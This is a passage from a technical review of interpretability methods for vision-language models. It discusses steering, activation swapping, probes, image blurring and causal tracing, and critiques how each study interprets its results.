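| Abstract concept | 25.3% | 16.0–36.0% | 0.429 | Late |

Deng and colleagues conclude that models store entities in a few layers and spread abstract concepts across many. The best layers differed between model families, so the last column doesn't describe models in general.

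The scoring may explain part of the contrast. GPT-4o judged whether the steered description contained the concept, and could count a success even when the original description already contained it. Such cases would occur at every layer, so if they made up much of the 25% for abstract concepts, success would look evenly spread even if steering worked in only a few layers. The prompts could also make emotions easier to steer, since asking about a picture's emotional atmosphere makes an emotion word more likely. Applying random vectors with the same prompts would measure both effects.

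Deng and colleagues also subtracted entity vectors from images that contained the entity. The models then mentioned the entity much less often, especially after edits in deep layers, which suggests that they needed something along that direction to name it. Yet the raw score for the entity's name rose enormously. Deng and colleagues think the model was compensating by paying more attention to the image. But a word's probability depends on its score relative to all the others, so a simpler possibility is that the edit raised the scores of many words.

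### Swapping activations between two images

A swap uses two inputs, a and b, that differ in one respect. The researcher runs the model on both, then replaces the activation at layer l and position p of run a with the corresponding activation from run b:

h_a(l, p) ← h_b(l, p)

A narrower version swaps only the part along one direction w:

h′ = h_a + (w · h_b − w · h_a) w

If the output moves toward the output for b, the difference at that point is enough to affect the answer. If it doesn't, the later layers may not use the difference, or they may get the same information from positions that still belong to a.

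Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of pictures, each with an original and a copy edited to change a familiar number, for instance by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the originals but only 6 of the edited copies. It usually gave the familiar number for both pictures in a pair.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the true count was available by training a nonlinear probe at the last prompt position of each layer, using ordinary photographs whose objects the model had counted correctly. For 49.8% of the edited pictures on which the model gave the familiar number, the probe assigned the true count more than 50% probability at some intermediate layer, compared with 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. In later layers, the probes increasingly favored the familiar number.

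They then measured how much each edit changed the probe's preference for the true count over the familiar one, and how much it changed the model's own preference. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 35, the two changes were only weakly related in layers 12 to 23 but strongly related in layers 24 to 35. The 7-billion-parameter version and a LLaVA model also showed a strong relationship in their late layers, though it began at different relative depths.

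These relationships are still correlations, so Zhou and colleagues also tested the effect of swapping representations, but only in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. While the model processed the original picture, they replaced its representation at the last prompt position with the one from the edited picture. The model's preference for the edited count, measured as the difference between the two answers' raw scores, rose by an average of 0.067 when they swapped after layer 26, 0.223 after layer 27 and 0.301 after the final layer.

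The last position after the last layer determines the answer, so the final figure is the full effect of the edited picture. Swapping after layer 26 produced 22% of that effect, and swapping after layer 27 produced 74%. Almost all of the increase came from the attention step in layer 27, which brings in information from other positions.

So before layer 27, most of the information that changed the answer was still in the image tokens or the words of the question, where a swap at the last position couldn't detect its influence. The experiment shows when this information reaches the last position in a form that affects the answer, but not when the model first uses the image. The probes found the count at the last position in earlier layers, but it had little effect on the output, which supports the claim that the model largely didn't use it.

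Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the middle layers also matter. Further training on the edited pictures raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 11.6% to 65.2%. When they put only the newly trained middle layers into the original model, its accuracy rose to 24.3%, even though those layers may not have worked well with the original ones.

### Activations that no real input produces

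Editing activations can put a model into a state that no real image or text would cause. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in which all natural activations lie within a circle of radius r centered at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of one natural activation, (r, 0), with the second coordinate of another, (0, r), gives (r, r), which is outside the circle at a distance of r√2 from the center. They also found that three common methods, including adding mean differences and swapping learned subspaces, moved the activations of real models away from their natural distribution.

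Some of these departures are harmless. If an edit adds an unnatural part v to the activations h, and the next step multiplies the result by a matrix W for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and v has no effect downstream. Other departures activate a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs. The edit may then produce the expected answer through that pathway, and the researcher would mistake it for the model's normal mechanism.

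*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test how well researchers can detect such cases. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts but could switch on after an edit. Measuring how far an edited vector lay from its nearest natural neighbors did not reliably reveal which successes depended on a planted pathway. On one task, this measure did worse than chance in every model.

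A better test restricted the later units to the range of values they take on natural inputs and checked whether the effect of the edit disappeared. This detected most planted pathways, but did not reliably detect those that kept every unit within its normal range and made only the combination of values unnatural. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one task for one kind of edit, a swap along a direction trained to change the answer, with the directions most likely to carry the real information excluded.

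The steering and swapping studies of vision-language models predate this test. Strong steering is risky. When Deng and colleagues set α to 5 in the last layers, success collapsed, probably because the edit disrupted text generation. Zhou and colleagues' swaps are safer in one respect, because each vector they inserted came from a real picture. But after a swap, the vector at the last position came from one picture and the image tokens from another, which would never occur naturally.

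### Blurring the image step by step

Zhou and colleagues' second test changes the image instead of the activations. They took questions from twelve benchmarks and blurred each image at seven increasing strengths. An answer counted as unchanged at level i only if it had stayed the same at every level up to that point:

Cᵢ = 1 if A₁ = A₂ = … = Aᵢ, and 0 otherwise

A₁ is the answer for the original image. The run must be unbroken so that answers that change and later return by luck are excluded. At the strongest blur, which made the outlines of objects unrecognizable, 32.2% of answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B had never changed, compared with 28.7% from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48.1% from LLaVA.

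On RePOPE, a test of whether objects are present, blurring the images reduced overall accuracy from 92.7% to 56.8%, while the answers that didn't change were 93.3% correct. Zhou and colleagues conclude that benchmarks reward answers that don't respond to visual detail. However, an unchanged answer is equally accurate on the original and blurred images, so the 93.3% shows only that these answers were about as accurate as the rest before blurring. Some questions may also need no fine detail, and a model that relied on a scene's colors or layout could have good reason to keep its answer.

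The models answered 34% to 38% of the questions correctly without any image, so some answers probably came from the text alone. But, as with *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, only probes trained on the same questions could show whether a model ignored available information when it gave a particular answer.

### Influential patches in image encoders

Causal tracing applies swaps to a damaged image. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, used it to find out which patches in CLIP's image encoder affect how well an image matches a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt". They recorded the similarity score for the clean image, s_clean, and for a copy with added noise, s_corr. They then restored the clean activation of one patch at one layer of the noisy run and recorded the new score, s_patch. The patch's causal contribution is the share of the lost similarity that it restores:

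Γ = (s_patch − s_corr) / (s_clean − s_corr)

For comparison, they measured how much each patch overlapped with a box around the object in the phrase. Across 100 samples, the correlation between contribution and overlap was only 0.062. In six larger vision-language models, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.09, depending on the model and how they damaged the image. Some patches with a large effect didn't overlap with the object.

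The overlap score makes the mismatch look worse than it is. It divides the area shared by the patch and the box by the total area they cover, so a small patch inside a large box scores close to zero. Kumar S and colleagues give an example where a patch has a contribution of 0.718 but an overlap of only 0.049. A patch entirely inside a box about 20 times its size would get the same score. Recording the share of each patch that falls inside the box would avoid this.

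Attention mixes information between patches at every layer, so a patch outside the box may carry information about the object. The influence of such a patch in a later layer doesn't show that the model used the wrong part of the image. Restoring one patch at a time can also miss information that several patches share. Kumar S and colleagues describe their results for the larger models as preliminary, and one of the six had only one run.

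### Where visual information takes effect

*Line of Sight* finds that edits work best in the early to middle layers, while Zhou and colleagues find little effect until the late ones. These results are compatible because *Line of Sight* edited the image tokens, while Zhou and colleagues edited the last position of the prompt. If visual information moves from the image tokens to the words and reaches the last position later, both patterns should appear. In the driving study, probe performance at the last position also rose in the late layers.

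The late peaks that Deng and colleagues found for entities and abstract concepts are harder to fit into this route. An edit just before the output can directly raise the probability of a word without affecting how the model processes the image, so its success is weak evidence that the model represents the concept in the last layers. Causal tracing examines an earlier stage, the image encoder, and can't show when the language model uses the encoder's output.

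The result from Qwen2.5-VL-3B may conflict with *Line of Sight*, which concludes that LLaVA-NEXT hardly uses the image tokens after layer 12. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the attention step in layer 27 collected information about the edited count from elsewhere in the prompt. If that information came directly from the image tokens, the model was still using them three quarters of the way through its layers. The tasks might explain the difference, since counting legs requires more detail than naming the main object. Swapping the image tokens, the question words and the last position separately, in both models and with the same pairs of pictures, would show whether the models differ in how late they use the image tokens.
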